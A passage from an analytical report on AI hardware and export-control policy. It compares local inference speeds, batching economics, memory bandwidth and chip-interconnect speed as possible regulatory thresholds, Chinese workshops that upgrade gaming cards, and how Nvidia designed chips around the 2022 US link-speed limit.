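| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, about 2-bit | 32K | 1,778 | 18 seconds | 113.9 |
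| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, about 2-bit | 200,000 | 1,968 | 102 seconds | 93.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash-Next, 6-bit | 128K | about 4,100 | about 32 seconds | 96.5 |

All these tests used speculative decoding, so the plain ceiling doesn't apply to them. The DeepSeek speeds also vary unevenly with prompt length, rising from 28 tokens a second with a short prompt to 108 at 4,000 tokens, then falling to 51 at 8,000. RigBase attributes this to how many guesses the model accepted. Each figure comes from a single public upload, so small differences between them mean little. Still, all the results show that one person can now run a large mixture-of-experts model several times faster than they can read, even with a book-length prompt. Such a prompt takes a minute or more to process, but usually only once per conversation, because the machine keeps the cache and then processes only new text.

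In *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, Viticci (2026) found the machine fast enough to run his personal AI assistants entirely on local models. Laptops are fast enough for smaller models. RigBase's *Mac and MacBook local AI* (2026) lists an M5 Max running Qwen4 35B-A3B, which has 3 billion active parameters, at 167 tokens a second with speculative decoding.

### Batching

Serving a single user leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. A server uses that capacity by batching, or processing many users' answers at the same time. The chip reads each layer's parameters once and applies them to every user's current token. Producing one token for each of 32 users therefore takes hardly more memory traffic than producing one token for a single user, apart from reading each user's cache.

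Desk-side machines can also serve many requests at once. Running Llama 3.1 8B, LMSYS's Spark produced 20.5 tokens a second for one request and a total of 368 for 32 simultaneous requests. Each user's speed fell to 11.5 tokens a second, but the total rose eighteenfold. A small office could share such a machine, at least with a model of that size.

Larger or less well-tuned setups gain less from batching. AI-Radar's *Inference Benchmarks* reports that batching raised an M5 Max's output by at most 2.54 times. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026), citing StorageReview's tests, reports that the best total among machines under that price was 40 tokens a second for eight requests, or five per user.

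Mixture-of-experts models make small batches much less efficient. In most of its layers, DeepSeek-V3 picks 8 of 256 experts for each token. If the choices are independent and evenly spread, the share of experts that *n* users need at one step is

1 − (1 − 8/256)ⁿ

The chip reads 3% of the experts for one user, 22% for eight, 64% for 32 and nearly all for a thousand. Adding a few users therefore makes it read much more data, and batching gives its full benefit only once nearly every expert is in use.

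The next table applies this to DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits, on a 512GB Mac Studio and on a server with eight B300 chips. Each user has 8,000 tokens of text, which adds 0.56GB of cache. Each step generates one new token for every user. The speeds are upper limits set by memory bandwidth, and the server's figure also assumes that the links between its chips don't slow it down.

| Machine | Users at once | Data read per step | Tokens/s per user | Total tokens/s |
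|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 1 | 19GB | 63 | 63 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 8 | 86GB | 14 | 111 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 32 | 235GB | 5 | 163 |
| Server, eight B300s | 1,000 | 898GB | 71 | about 71,000 |

The server has 53 times the Mac's memory bandwidth but can produce over 1,100 times as many tokens as a Mac serving one user. Much of this advantage comes from memory capacity. A thousand users' caches take 562GB, which is more than the Mac's entire memory but fits easily in the server's 2,304GB.

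To match the server's total with one user per machine, a company would need about 1,100 Mac Studios, costing $25 million at $22,299 each. Real servers fall well short of that total. But even if the server reached only a quarter of it and the Macs ran at their maximum speed, the Macs would cost over $6 million, far more than an eight-chip server. The energy gap is similarly large: at full power the Mac uses 7.6 joules per token, compared with about 0.16 for the server's chips. Cooling and other parts add to the server's energy use, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

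For a private owner, the cost per token depends mostly on how often the machine is in use. A Mac Studio generating 40 tokens a second, about two-thirds of its ceiling, would produce 3.8 billion tokens if it ran day and night for three years, at a hardware cost of $5.90 per million. At two hours a day, the cost rises to about $71 per million. Viticci, who likes the machine, concedes that several years of Anthropic's most expensive subscription would cost less and perform better. He runs models locally partly for privacy and enjoyment.

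### Memory bandwidth as a legal line

Memory bandwidth separates today's machines better than memory capacity does. The RTX Pro 6000 has the fastest memory of any ordinary desk-side product, at 1,792GB per second, while an H100 reads 3,350GB per second and a B300 reads 8,000GB. A limit of 2,500GB per second per chip would cover the H100, the B300 and the DGX Station, and would exempt the Macs, the Spark, Strix Halo and the RTX Pro 6000. It would also exempt some slower data-center cards, such as Nvidia's L40S, which reads 864GB per second. The limit would have to apply per chip because a workstation with two RTX Pro 6000s has 3,584GB per second in total.

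The gap may not last. Memory bandwidth is the number of data lines multiplied by the speed of each line, and Apple gets more of it from LPDDR by using more lines. The M5 Max has 512, twice as many as the Spark, and Tom's Hardware notes that no comparable unified-memory chip has a connection as wide as those in Apple's Max and Ultra chips. Wider connections make a chip larger and more expensive, but nothing restricts them to data centers. If Apple raises bandwidth by half every eighteen months, as it just did, a Mac Studio would pass 2,500GB per second in about three years. Other makers have moved more slowly. Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro* (2026) describes a ServeTheHome test in which AMD's successor to Strix Halo only tied with a fast Strix Halo machine.

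Exempting desk-side machines from a bandwidth limit barely weakens control over who can serve a powerful model to the public, because a service with a million users couldn't run on them at a competitive price. But a limit with that exemption does almost nothing to keep a particular model out of one person's hands. At 40 tokens a second, one Mac Studio can produce about 3.5 million tokens a day, enough to keep an AI agent working around the clock.

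## One chip sold for gaming, workstations and servers

Nvidia sells the L40S for data centers and the RTX 4090 for gaming, but both cards use the same chip design, the AD102. The L40S reads its memory more slowly than the gaming card. Designing a large chip is very expensive, so Nvidia puts each design on several boards and sells them to different customers at very different prices. A rule that covers data-center cards but exempts gaming cards may therefore treat two copies of the same chip differently.

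### From one design to several cards

A graphics card is a circuit board with a graphics chip, memory chips, power circuits and a cooler. Nvidia uses the AD102 chip in the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card, as well as in the RTX 4090 and the L40S. The newer GB202 chip is in the RTX 5090 gaming card and in three editions of the RTX Pro 6000. When Nvidia announced the RTX Pro series, it called the Workstation Edition and the lower-power Max-Q edition "Desktop GPUs" and the Server Edition a "Data center GPU".

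Large chips often have small manufacturing defects, so Nvidia switches off some of their processing units so it can still sell them. The full GB202 has 192 of these units. The RTX Pro 6000 uses 188 and the RTX 5090 uses 170, according to Chips and Cheese's independent analysis, *Blackwell*.

The next table compares the cards, using figures from NVIDIA's papers on the workstation cards and the gaming cards, its datasheet for the L40S and its *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition*. The last column gives the rounded TPP, calculated from the speeds without sparsity.

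| Card | Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Own fan | Power | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | AD102 | 24GB | 1,008GB/s | yes | 450W | 5,300 |
| RTX 6000 Ada | AD102 | 48GB | 960GB/s | yes | 300W | 5,800 |
| L40S | AD102 | 48GB | 864GB/s | no | 350W | 5,900 |
| RTX 5090 | GB202 | 32GB | 1,792GB/s | yes | 575W | 6,700 |
| RTX Pro 6000 Workstation | GB202 | 96GB | 1,792GB/s | yes | 600W | 8,100 |
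| RTX Pro 6000 Max-Q | GB202 | 96GB | 1,792GB/s | yes | 300W | 7,000 |
| RTX Pro 6000 Server | GB202 | 96GB | 1,597GB/s | no | 400 to 600W | about 8,000 |

Memory size is the clearest difference, with two or three times as much on the professional cards. Arithmetic speed differs much less, and power draw is a poor guide to it. The Max-Q edition draws half as much power as the Workstation Edition, but its peak speed is only 13% lower.

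TPP is based on peak speed, so it doesn't reflect one large difference between the workstation and gaming cards. When a chip multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the products, it can keep the running total in 16 bits or in 32. Training usually needs 32 bits, because rounding in a 16-bit total can erase small additions. The workstation cards are equally fast either way, but the gaming cards drop to half speed with 32-bit totals. With those totals, the RTX 6000 Ada is 2.2 times as fast as the RTX 4090, although it has only 11% more cores. Nvidia presumably slows the gaming cards on purpose, since the chip design is the same.

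Error correction repairs memory bits that flip by accident, which matters in a server that runs for months. It used to be a selling point of professional cards, but the GB202 cards all use GDDR7, which has single-bit correction built into each memory chip. According to NVIDIA's workstation paper, this correction is always on, even in gaming cards. The professional cards add further checks.

The server cards have no fans because the server's own fans blow air through them. According to *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition 96GB*, a product page from the workstation builder Puget Systems, that card's display outputs don't work. The professional cards also have features that help several people share them. An owner can split an RTX Pro 6000 into as many as four isolated parts with 24GB each. The L40S can't do this, but it supports software that divides a card among virtual machines.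 It also checks at startup that its firmware is genuine. All seven cards connect through an ordinary PCIe slot and lack the fast links of a B300.

These differences cost professional buyers a lot. The RTX 4090 launched at $1,599, while the RTX 6000 Ada cost about $7,000, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs*. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*, while the RTX Pro 6000 cost about $8,500. By October 2026, versions of the RTX 5090 from Nvidia's partners started at $8,500, according to Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), a summary of a Tom's Hardware report. The RTX Pro 6000 had by then reached at least €16,500, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026).

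### Nvidia's ban on gaming cards in data centers

Nvidia has also tried to separate the two markets by contract. Around New Year 2018, it added a clause on data-center use to the license for its GeForce driver, the software that lets a computer use Nvidia's gaming cards. The Register (2018) found a copy of the license from December 31, 2017 without the clause. Under Nvidia's current license, the software is "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing, and customers may not use it to provide commercial hosting.

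Nvidia said it hadn't designed gaming cards to run around the clock in stacked racks, Data Center Dynamics reported. It also said it didn't mean to stop researchers who use the cards below data-center scale. The explanation is hard to reconcile with the blockchain exception, since cryptocurrency miners also run racks of cards day and night. Many people suspected that Nvidia mainly wanted companies to buy its more expensive cards, and The Register's coverage of the change reflected that suspicion.

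The clause is a possible model for regulation because it restricts where and how a customer uses a card, which works even if gaming and server cards contain the same chip. But the license never defines "datacenter", so it is hard to say whether a university's server room with twenty cards counts. The license also covers only the software, not the sale of the card. A customer who breaks it loses the right to use the driver and has to destroy all copies, but Nvidia can enforce this only if it learns of the violation. A government could impose harsher penalties, but it would have the same trouble detecting violations.

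### A data-center chip under a desk

With the DGX Station, Nvidia did the reverse and put a data-center chip in a desktop computer. The machine combines a B300 graphics chip with Nvidia's 72-core Grace processor, a pairing it calls the GB300. The graphics chip has 252GB of HBM and the processor has LPDDR, but according to an Nvidia datasheet from August 2026, either one can use all 748GB of memory.

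Nvidia originally promised 288GB of HBM at 8,000GB per second, as in its servers, but reduced both figures shortly before the launch in March 2026. The new figures match a chip with seven of its eight memory stacks working. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX Station Systems Available At Last* (2026) therefore concludes that Nvidia seems to be using salvaged B300 chips. If so, Nvidia can use the desk-side machine to sell data-center chips that aren't good enough for its servers.

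The machine is still powerful despite the missing stack. The datasheet lists 15 petaflops on 4-bit numbers without sparsity, which gives a TPP of 60,000. That is the TPP of 3.8 H100s, or about thirty DGX Sparks.

In June, NVIDIA said that the Windows version would run models of up to 1 trillion parameters. Models of that size fit at 4 bits, but more than half of the model can end up in the LPDDR memory, which at 396GB per second is slower than the memory of an M5 Max laptop. The "4-bit" file of Mistral Large 4 takes 605GB, so 353GB of it, or 58%, would have to go in the LPDDR. Generating each token requires reading about 28GB of parameters. If the same share of those is in the LPDDR, reading them takes about 42 milliseconds, which limits the machine to 24 tokens a second. Software can raise that limit by using the HBM for the layers that every token needs. A model that fits entirely in the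 HBM could run up to six times as fast as on an M5 Ultra.

ServeTheHome describes the machine's 1,600 watts as the limit of a North American 120-volt outlet. Asus, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, MSI and Supermicro all offer it (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches DGX Station with its bleeding-edge GB300 Grace Blackwell Superchip* (2026)). Most published no price, but ServeTheHome heard figures up to $125,000 and thought a price below $80,000 was highly unlikely. Another seller, BIZON, lists its *AI Station with NVIDIA GB300 Grace Blackwell Ultra Desktop Superchip* from $123,251 and ships it to US buyers within 7 to 10 days. BIZON had already sold out three earlier batches.

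Calling Supermicro's version a "desktop" doesn't establish where it will be used. Supermicro (2026), which announced general availability in June, says customers can stand the machine at a desk or mount it in a server rack, and recommends it to cloud companies as well as AI developers. An exemption for computers in desktop cases would cover one of these machines at a desk, and perhaps also a hundred of them in a data center. ServeTheHome sees the machine as more of a server for a small team, partly because it has no ordinary monitor output unless the buyer adds a graphics card.

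### How workshops double the memory of an RTX 4090

Chinese workshops have been turning gaming cards into something close to server cards since late 2023, when the United States restricted exports of the RTX 4090 to China. At first they kept the original amount of memory. Windows Central's *Chinese GPU recycling factories have a workaround* describes a factory where workers moved the graphics chip and memory from each card to a smaller board with a server-style cooler. An RTX 4090 can block four slots in a computer, but the rebuilt card takes up two, so more cards fit in one server.

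The workshops then began adding memory. The original board has places for twelve 2GB memory chips, all on one side. The workshops' newer boards have another twelve on the back, an arrangement Nvidia uses on its own professional cards. The workshop moves the graphics chip to the new board, fills both sides with memory and installs modified firmware so that the card can use all 48GB. Tom's Hardware reports a demonstration of the conversion by a Russian technician known as VIK-on. The extra memory chips share the graphics chip's existing data lines, so capacity doubles but bandwidth stays at about 1,000GB per second.

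The boards look professionally made. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* describes one that closely resembles Nvidia's previous generation of boards, which included a card with memory on both sides. The Russian YouTuber who took it apart thought it was well designed and linked it to Peladin, a Chinese maker of small PCs and graphics cards.

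The business exists because the upgrade is profitable. According to Tom's Hardware, the new board and cooler cost about $142 and twelve more memory chips about $288, for a total of $430. Including an RTX 4090 at its launch price, the upgraded card costs $2,029 and sells for around $3,320 in China.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090, rebuilt | RTX 6000 Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 24GB | 48GB | 48GB |
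| Memory bandwidth | 1,008GB/s | about 1,000GB/s | 960GB/s |
| TPP | 5,300 | 5,300 | 5,800 |
| Official warranty | yes | no | yes |
| Price | $1,599 at launch | about $3,320 in China | about $7,000 |

### Who uses the rebuilt cards

The first public sign of the 48GB cards came in August 2024, when a customer of AutoDL, a Chinese company that rents out computing power, noticed that his rented card had 48GB of memory. The card was an RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower RTX 4090 made for China, and the log files still listed it under that name (Notebookcheck's *RTX 4090 D with 48 GB and RTX 4080 Super*). AutoDL also offered an RTX 4080 Super with 32GB instead of 16GB. If AutoDL ran these cards with Nvidia's GeForce driver, it was breaking the ban on commercial hosting.

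TweakTown reported that the 32GB card rented for $0.03 an hour. That would only about cover the electricity for a card drawing 320 watts at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so the price was probably a promotion or a mistake. The 48GB RTX 4090 D sold for about $2,500 at the time.

Hardware Corner's *First Teardown* found that a 48GB RTX 4090 ran 70-billion-parameter models well and worked with standard drivers. Such a model is too big for an ordinary RTX 4090 even at 4 bits, and the rebuilt card can produce at most about 29 tokens a second with it. Hardware Corner also warns that the card is extremely loud, probably has a used graphics chip, has no official support, and may vary in quality from one unit to the next.

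In April 2025, some data centers that had bought 48GB cards were reselling them, according to Liang and Chen's *China's AI data centers resort to reselling graphics cards* in the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes. The operators refurbished the cards and sold them as new, because earning back the purchase price from rentals would have taken three to five years (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*). TechRadar reported resale prices of 20,000 to 40,000 yuan, or roughly $2,700 to $5,500. It also reported that such data centers need to use at least 70% of their capacity to break even, and that many were using less than 20%. This trade complicates a rule based on how a card is used, because the same card can go from a gamer to a workshop, then to a data center, and then back to a private buyer.

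Nobody seems to know how many rebuilt cards exist. In *Chinese developers create modified 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D* (2024), Campbell wrote that large cloud platforms were using them "in high volumes", but he had no pictures of the cards and gave no count. The firmest number comes from a factory manager, who told the Financial Times that he had overseen the dismantling of more than 4,000 gaming cards in one December (Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*). If they were all RTX 4090s, they would equal about 1,300 H100-equivalents. But that count dates from the first wave, when the workshops weren't yet adding memory.

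The trade has also spread to cheaper cards. In August 2026 TweakTown reported 32GB versions of the plain RTX 4080 on China's second-hand market and said the trade seemed to be growing.

### Rebuilt RTX 5090s

The evidence on the RTX 5090 is weaker. In September 2025 a 128GB version, described as a prototype, appeared at $13,000 (Tom's Hardware's *Upgraded Nvidia RTX 5090 gets 128GB VRAM and $13,000 price tag*). A year later a 96GB version was listed for less than $4,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*. Gerke, in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht*, wrote that the price and specifications raised questions. Those doubts are justified, because the listing was about a third cheaper than an ordinary RTX 5090 and the seller would have earned more by selling the card unmodified.

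A more believable example appeared in November 2026, in a complete PC offered only to business customers on the Chinese marketplace Goofish. HardverFokusz.hu reports that it had a GB202 chip and 3GB memory modules, and that VIK-on believes it is based on an RTX Pro 6000 Max-Q, which has 96GB from the factory. That would make sense, since a workshop that can get the right board doesn't have to design one.

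A leaked video from October 2026 suggests a much larger trade. It reportedly shows workers moving RTX 5090 chips and their memory to server-style boards, and Tom's Hardware estimated that workshops convert thousands of cards a day. A thousand cards a day would come to about 420 H100-equivalents. The estimate rests on the leaked footage, though, and Fox and Lion don't say in their summary that these cards get more memory. Workshops also couldn't keep up that pace for long if the same report is right that Nvidia has stopped making the RTX 5090 and American shops have almost none left.

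### What a workshop can't change

A rebuilt RTX 4090 has a new board, a new cooler and twice the memory, but its TPP is still about 5,300 because a workshop can't add arithmetic units to the chip. This is a reason for rule-makers to define hardware by the chip's arithmetic performance. If a rule exempted cards with up to 32GB, an RTX 4090 would qualify when first sold and stop qualifying after a rebuild, when no manufacturer or exporter is there to check. A rule based on product name or type of cooler would fail in the same way.

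However, a limit based on TPP won't separate gaming products from data-center products. The RTX 5090 has a higher TPP than the L40S, so any limit low enough to cover this data-center card would also cover Nvidia's top gaming card. A regulator who wants a limit that still applies after a card is rebuilt has to accept that it will cover some gaming cards.

The rebuilt cards give buyers little that isn't already on sale, since Nvidia makes a 48GB card with the same chip, and a Mac Studio or DGX Spark offers more memory per dollar. Buyers mainly get fast memory at half the price of the professional card, without a warranty. A large company that needs thousands of reliable cards would probably choose something else if it could. Gaming cards also aren't Chinese firms' only source of second-hand hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* reports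 that they rebuild used A100s and H100s, Nvidia's older data-center chips, into systems for running models.

Rebuilding also doesn't increase the total number of chips. Every 48GB card uses up an RTX 4090, and Tom's Hardware noted that those were already becoming scarce. The workshops matter most where a government has tried to restrict data-center chips but left gaming cards easier to buy, because they can turn gaming cards into substitutes for the restricted chips.

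## Links between chips as a dividing line

Workshops can double the memory of an RTX 4090, but they can't add NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia's data-center chips, because the card's graphics chip has no circuits for it. Macs and the DGX Spark have no connection nearly as fast. Link speed is therefore an obvious candidate for a legal dividing line, and US export rules used a link-speed threshold from October 2022 until November 2023.

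### Why training needs constant communication

A developer with a thousand machines usually has them train copies of the same model on different text. After processing its share of the text, each machine has its own gradients, one number per parameter, for adjusting the model to reduce its error. The machines average their gradients at every step to keep the copies identical, and a long training run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times.

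In the usual method, the machines pass pieces of the sum around a ring. With *n* machines, the amount each one has to send per step is

data sent = 2 × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n* × size of the gradients

For two machines, this equals the size of the gradients, and for a large number it approaches twice that.

Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers have to split them across several. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the layers and sends its results, a small amount of data, to the next chip. Tensor parallelism divides every layer among several chips, which have to combine their partial results several times per layer. Expert parallelism, used for mixture-of-experts models, puts the experts on different chips and sends each token's data to its experts and back.

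### Link speeds in the same units

Nvidia advertises NVLink speeds as the sum of both directions, in gigabytes per second. Makers of network ports usually give the speed in one direction, in gigabits per second. The table converts everything to gigabytes per second in one direction.

| Link | Found in | Maker's figure | One direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink 6 | Rubin, Nvidia's newest data-center chip | 3,000 or 3,600GB/s, both directions | 1,500 or 1,800GB/s |
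| NVLink 5 | B300 | 1,800GB/s, both directions | 900GB/s |
| NVLink 4 | H100 | 900GB/s, both directions | 450GB/s |
| PCIe 5.0 slot | RTX 5090, RTX Pro 6000 | 128GB/s, both directions | 64GB/s |
| Network port | DGX Spark | 200Gb/s | 25GB/s |
| Thunderbolt 5 | Mac Studio, MacBook Pro | 80Gb/s, or 120Gb/s one way | 10GB/s, or 15GB/s one way |

Nvidia lists 3,600GB per second for Rubin in its NVLink overview, where it calls the specifications preliminary, and 3,000GB on the product page for the finished rack. Thunderbolt 5 reaches 120Gb per second only in a mode meant for displays, which cuts the return direction to 40Gb. Machines that exchange gradients send and receive at the same time, so 10GB (80Gb) per second is the fairer figure for them.

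A B300's links are 90 times as fast as Thunderbolt 5, 36 times as fast as the Spark's port and 14 times as fast as a PCIe 5 slot.

Some gaming and workstation cards used to have NVLink. Owners could join two RTX 2080 Ti cards from 2018, two RTX 3090s from 2020, or two RTX A6000 workstation cards with a small bridge across the top. On the RTX 3090, the bridge carried about 56GB per second in each direction. Nvidia left NVLink out of the RTX 4090 and the RTX 6000 Ada, both announced in September 2022. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had wanted the space on the chip for other things. The export rule came out a few weeks after the announcement, so it can't have been the reason.

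The gap has grown since then. In 2020 Nvidia's data-center chip, the A100, had links about five times as fast as the RTX 3090's bridge.

### What a slow link costs in training

The gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140GB at 16 bits each. Sending them once takes 14 seconds over Thunderbolt 5 and 0.16 seconds over a B300's NVLink. Whether 14 seconds matters depends on how long the machines calculate between exchanges.

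Suppose the developer uses 4 million tokens per step and divides them equally among the machines. Each machine sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak, and each token takes six operations per parameter. Suppose also that every machine has room for the whole training job (about a terabyte with common methods) and finishes calculating before it starts to send data.

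| Machines | Calculation per step | Exchange, Thunderbolt 5 | Share of step | Exchange, NVLink 5 | Share of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 minutes | 14 seconds | 0.7% | 0.16 seconds | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 42 seconds | 28 seconds | 40% | 0.31 seconds | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.2 seconds | 28 seconds | 87% | 0.31 seconds | 7% |

The slow link hardly matters with two machines, but with a thousand, the machines spend most of their time waiting, and the group trains only about 130 times as fast as one machine. The developer could give each machine more tokens per step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra tokens improve each step very little.

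The last NVLink figure is hypothetical, because Nvidia's current racks connect at most 72 chips with NVLink. Larger clusters use slower network links between racks and reduce the load by having each chip send only part of the gradients. Real systems also start sending the first gradients while they are still calculating the rest. In the example, all of the NVLink exchange could happen during that calculation, but only a small part of the Thunderbolt exchange could.

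A slow link also slows the work less when the machines are slow. At an eighth of the assumed speed, roughly what a DGX Spark might sustain, the calculation with a thousand machines takes 34 seconds, and Thunderbolt's share of that time falls to 45%. A limit on link speed therefore most affects large groups of fast chips, which the rules are usually meant to control.

Tensor parallelism needs much more bandwidth. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each of which passes on 8,192 numbers per token. If eight chips share every layer, each chip has to send about 9 megabytes for every token in training. This takes 0.01 milliseconds over a B300's NVLink and 0.9 milliseconds over Thunderbolt 5, while the chip's share of the arithmetic takes 0.13 milliseconds. Larger batches don't help, because every additional token adds the same amount of traffic.

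### The 600GB/s limit and the chips Nvidia designed around it

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, applied its new license requirement for China only to chips that were fast at both arithmetic and communication. A chip's trillions of operations per second times their bit length, essentially today's TPP, had to reach 4,800. The chip also had to be able to exchange at least 600GB per second with other chips, counting both directions and every connection except those to volatile memory, which a chip uses while running. The rule also counted chips that were "programmable to have" that transfer speed, so a maker couldn't avoid the requirement by slowing a fast chip with a removable software lock.

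The A100 exceeded both limits, though only slightly on arithmetic. A month after the rule came out, Nvidia had a replacement for China, the A800, whose NVLink ran at 400GB per second instead of 600. Nvidia told Reuters that the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", as Euronews (2022) reported. At least two large Chinese server makers were already offering the A800, and one had previously advertised the same product with an A100. Nvidia later made the H800 in the same way, by cutting the H100's NVLink from 900 to 400GB per second.

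The next table applies the 2022 rule to these chips and to a gaming card. The link speeds are totals for both directions and include the PCIe connection, because the rule counted all inputs and outputs.

| Chip | All links | TPP | Covered by the 2022 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 664GB/s | 4,992 | yes |
| A800 | 464GB/s | 4,992 | no |
| H100 | 1,028GB/s | 15,840 | yes |
| H800 | 528GB/s | 15,840 | no |
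| RTX 4090 | 64GB/s | 5,300 | no |

The rule had the same result for the RTX 4090, a gaming card that had never had fast links, and the H800, a leading data-center chip whose links had been slowed down. The H800 did more than three times as much arithmetic as the limit allowed for chips with fast links.

In *Wafer Wars*, an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) judged that the A800 and H800 performed almost identically to the original A100 and H100 in actual AI use. They reported that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of the modified chips to China.

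### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

The best-documented test of the H800 is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on 2,048 of the chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) calls the H800's reduced NVLink speed a challenge and explains how DeepSeek designed both the training software and the model around it.

DeepSeek's engineers gave up tensor parallelism in training. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the exchange of data between chips would take 16% as long as the calculation on an H100, but 35% as long on an H800, which has slower links. The engineers instead divided the layers into a pipeline and spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Each server had eight network cards, one per chip, and each card carried 50GB per second in one direction.

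NVLink inside a server was still about four times as fast as the network between servers, so DeepSeek designed the model to send less data over the network. Each token uses eight experts in a layer, and if they were in eight different servers, the token's data would have to cross the network eight times. DeepSeek restricted the router to choosing experts in at most four servers. The data crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then passes it on to the right chips, which at least halves the network traffic compared with the worst case.

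The chips also communicated while they calculated. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this could completely hide the time spent on traffic to the experts and between pipeline stages. Zhao and colleagues report that communication took up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units. The slower links didn't prevent DeepSeek from training a leading model, but it is hard to say how much of a disadvantage they were, because an H100 cluster would have needed some of this work too and DeepSeek published no comparison.

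The number of chips may have been a bigger constraint. DeepSeek's network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over two thousand. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to policy and regulatory constraints.

### Why the regulator removed the limit

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed the link test, effective November 17. It said it had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already controlled. The bureau didn't name the A800 or H800 in that explanation, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the link test.

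The bureau kept the arithmetic limit of 4,800 but dropped the link test. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, to stop buyers from combining many smaller data-center chips into an equally powerful system. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called such combinations "chiplet workarounds". The link test might have caught some of these systems, because small chips need fast links to work as one large chip. But a maker could always set the link speed slightly below the limit.

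The bureau's document is inconsistent about the transfer rate. When a commenter asked how to calculate it, the bureau replied that it was keeping that parameter in the revised entry, but the revised entry doesn't contain it.

Removing the link-speed test brought the H800 under the rule, and also the RTX 4090, whose TPP of 5,300 is above the limit. The card's slow links had kept it exempt under the old rule. The bureau then needed another way to treat gaming cards more leniently, so it based the distinction on whether a company had designed or marketed a chip for data centers.

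### The definition exporters use now

Link speed returned to the export rules in January 2026, but only as something to report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters seek case-by-case review of some chips bound for China or Macau, instead of facing a likely refusal. Applicants must state each chip's interconnect bandwidth, and an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chip doesn't exceed the stated figure.

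The rule defines interconnect bandwidth as the total data rate in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, including its connection to the rest of the computer. The definition excludes links to other chips in the same package. A separate measure covers memory bandwidth, and the bureau tells exporters not to count the same memory traffic in both.

The dies in Apple's M5 Ultra exchange over 4.4TB per second, several times the old limit, but the package exception excludes this bandwidth because the dies share a package. Without the exception, a link limit would cover a desk-side Mac that has no external connection faster than Thunderbolt.

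The bureau sets no maximum for interconnect bandwidth. A chip qualifies for the case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500GB per second, and the exporter meets the other conditions. Nvidia's H200, which the bureau names as an example, has the full 900GB per second of NVLink bandwidth and would have exceeded both of the 2022 limits.

### Using link speed again

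Link speed separates today's products more widely than memory bandwidth does. The RTX Pro 6000 reads its memory at more than half the speed of an H100, but its PCIe slot is only a seventh as fast as the H100's NVLink. A limit of 300GB per second, counting both directions together, would exempt every Mac, gaming card and workstation card on sale, but cover the H100, the B300 and even the slowed-down H800. It would also leave room for the next generation of PCIe, which doubles the slot's speed to 256GB per second.

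Such a limit would also take little away from private owners. A single machine doesn't need a fast link to another one, however large the model it runs, and makers have little reason to devote chip area to links that most customers would never use. This suggests that the gap in link speed could last longer than the gap in memory bandwidth, which Apple has been narrowing.

The DGX Station would still be hard to classify. Nvidia designed its B300 graphics chip with NVLink, but the machine's fastest external port carries only 100GB per second in each direction. A rule would probably cover the machine if it were based on the chip's link speed, but would exempt it if it were based on the speed of the external ports.

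That machine also shows how a maker could get around a link limit. If slow links were enough for an exemption, Nvidia could sell a B300 without NVLink and keep its 288GB of memory and full arithmetic speed. Makers have responded to other limits in the same way. After the 2023 rule dropped the link test, Nvidia designed the H20 for China with full-speed NVLink but only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The 2022 rule covered only chips above both the link and arithmetic limits. A rule that covered chips above either limit would be harder to design around, but it would cover the RTX 4090 again.

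A lower limit would restrict training more, and in 2023 the bureau asked for comments on an extreme version. It would exempt sets of chips that could communicate freely among themselves but exchange no more than 1GB per second with the outside in at least one direction. A set might contain up to 256 AI chips, which could use cryptographic signatures to recognize one another. The bureau wanted to allow small and medium-sized training while blocking the largest runs, and it asked for designs that would be difficult to circumvent. If a developer joined ten such sets of H100-class chips to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, each set would finish its calculation in 1.6 seconds and then need more than four minutes to exchange gradients, so communication would take 99% of the step.

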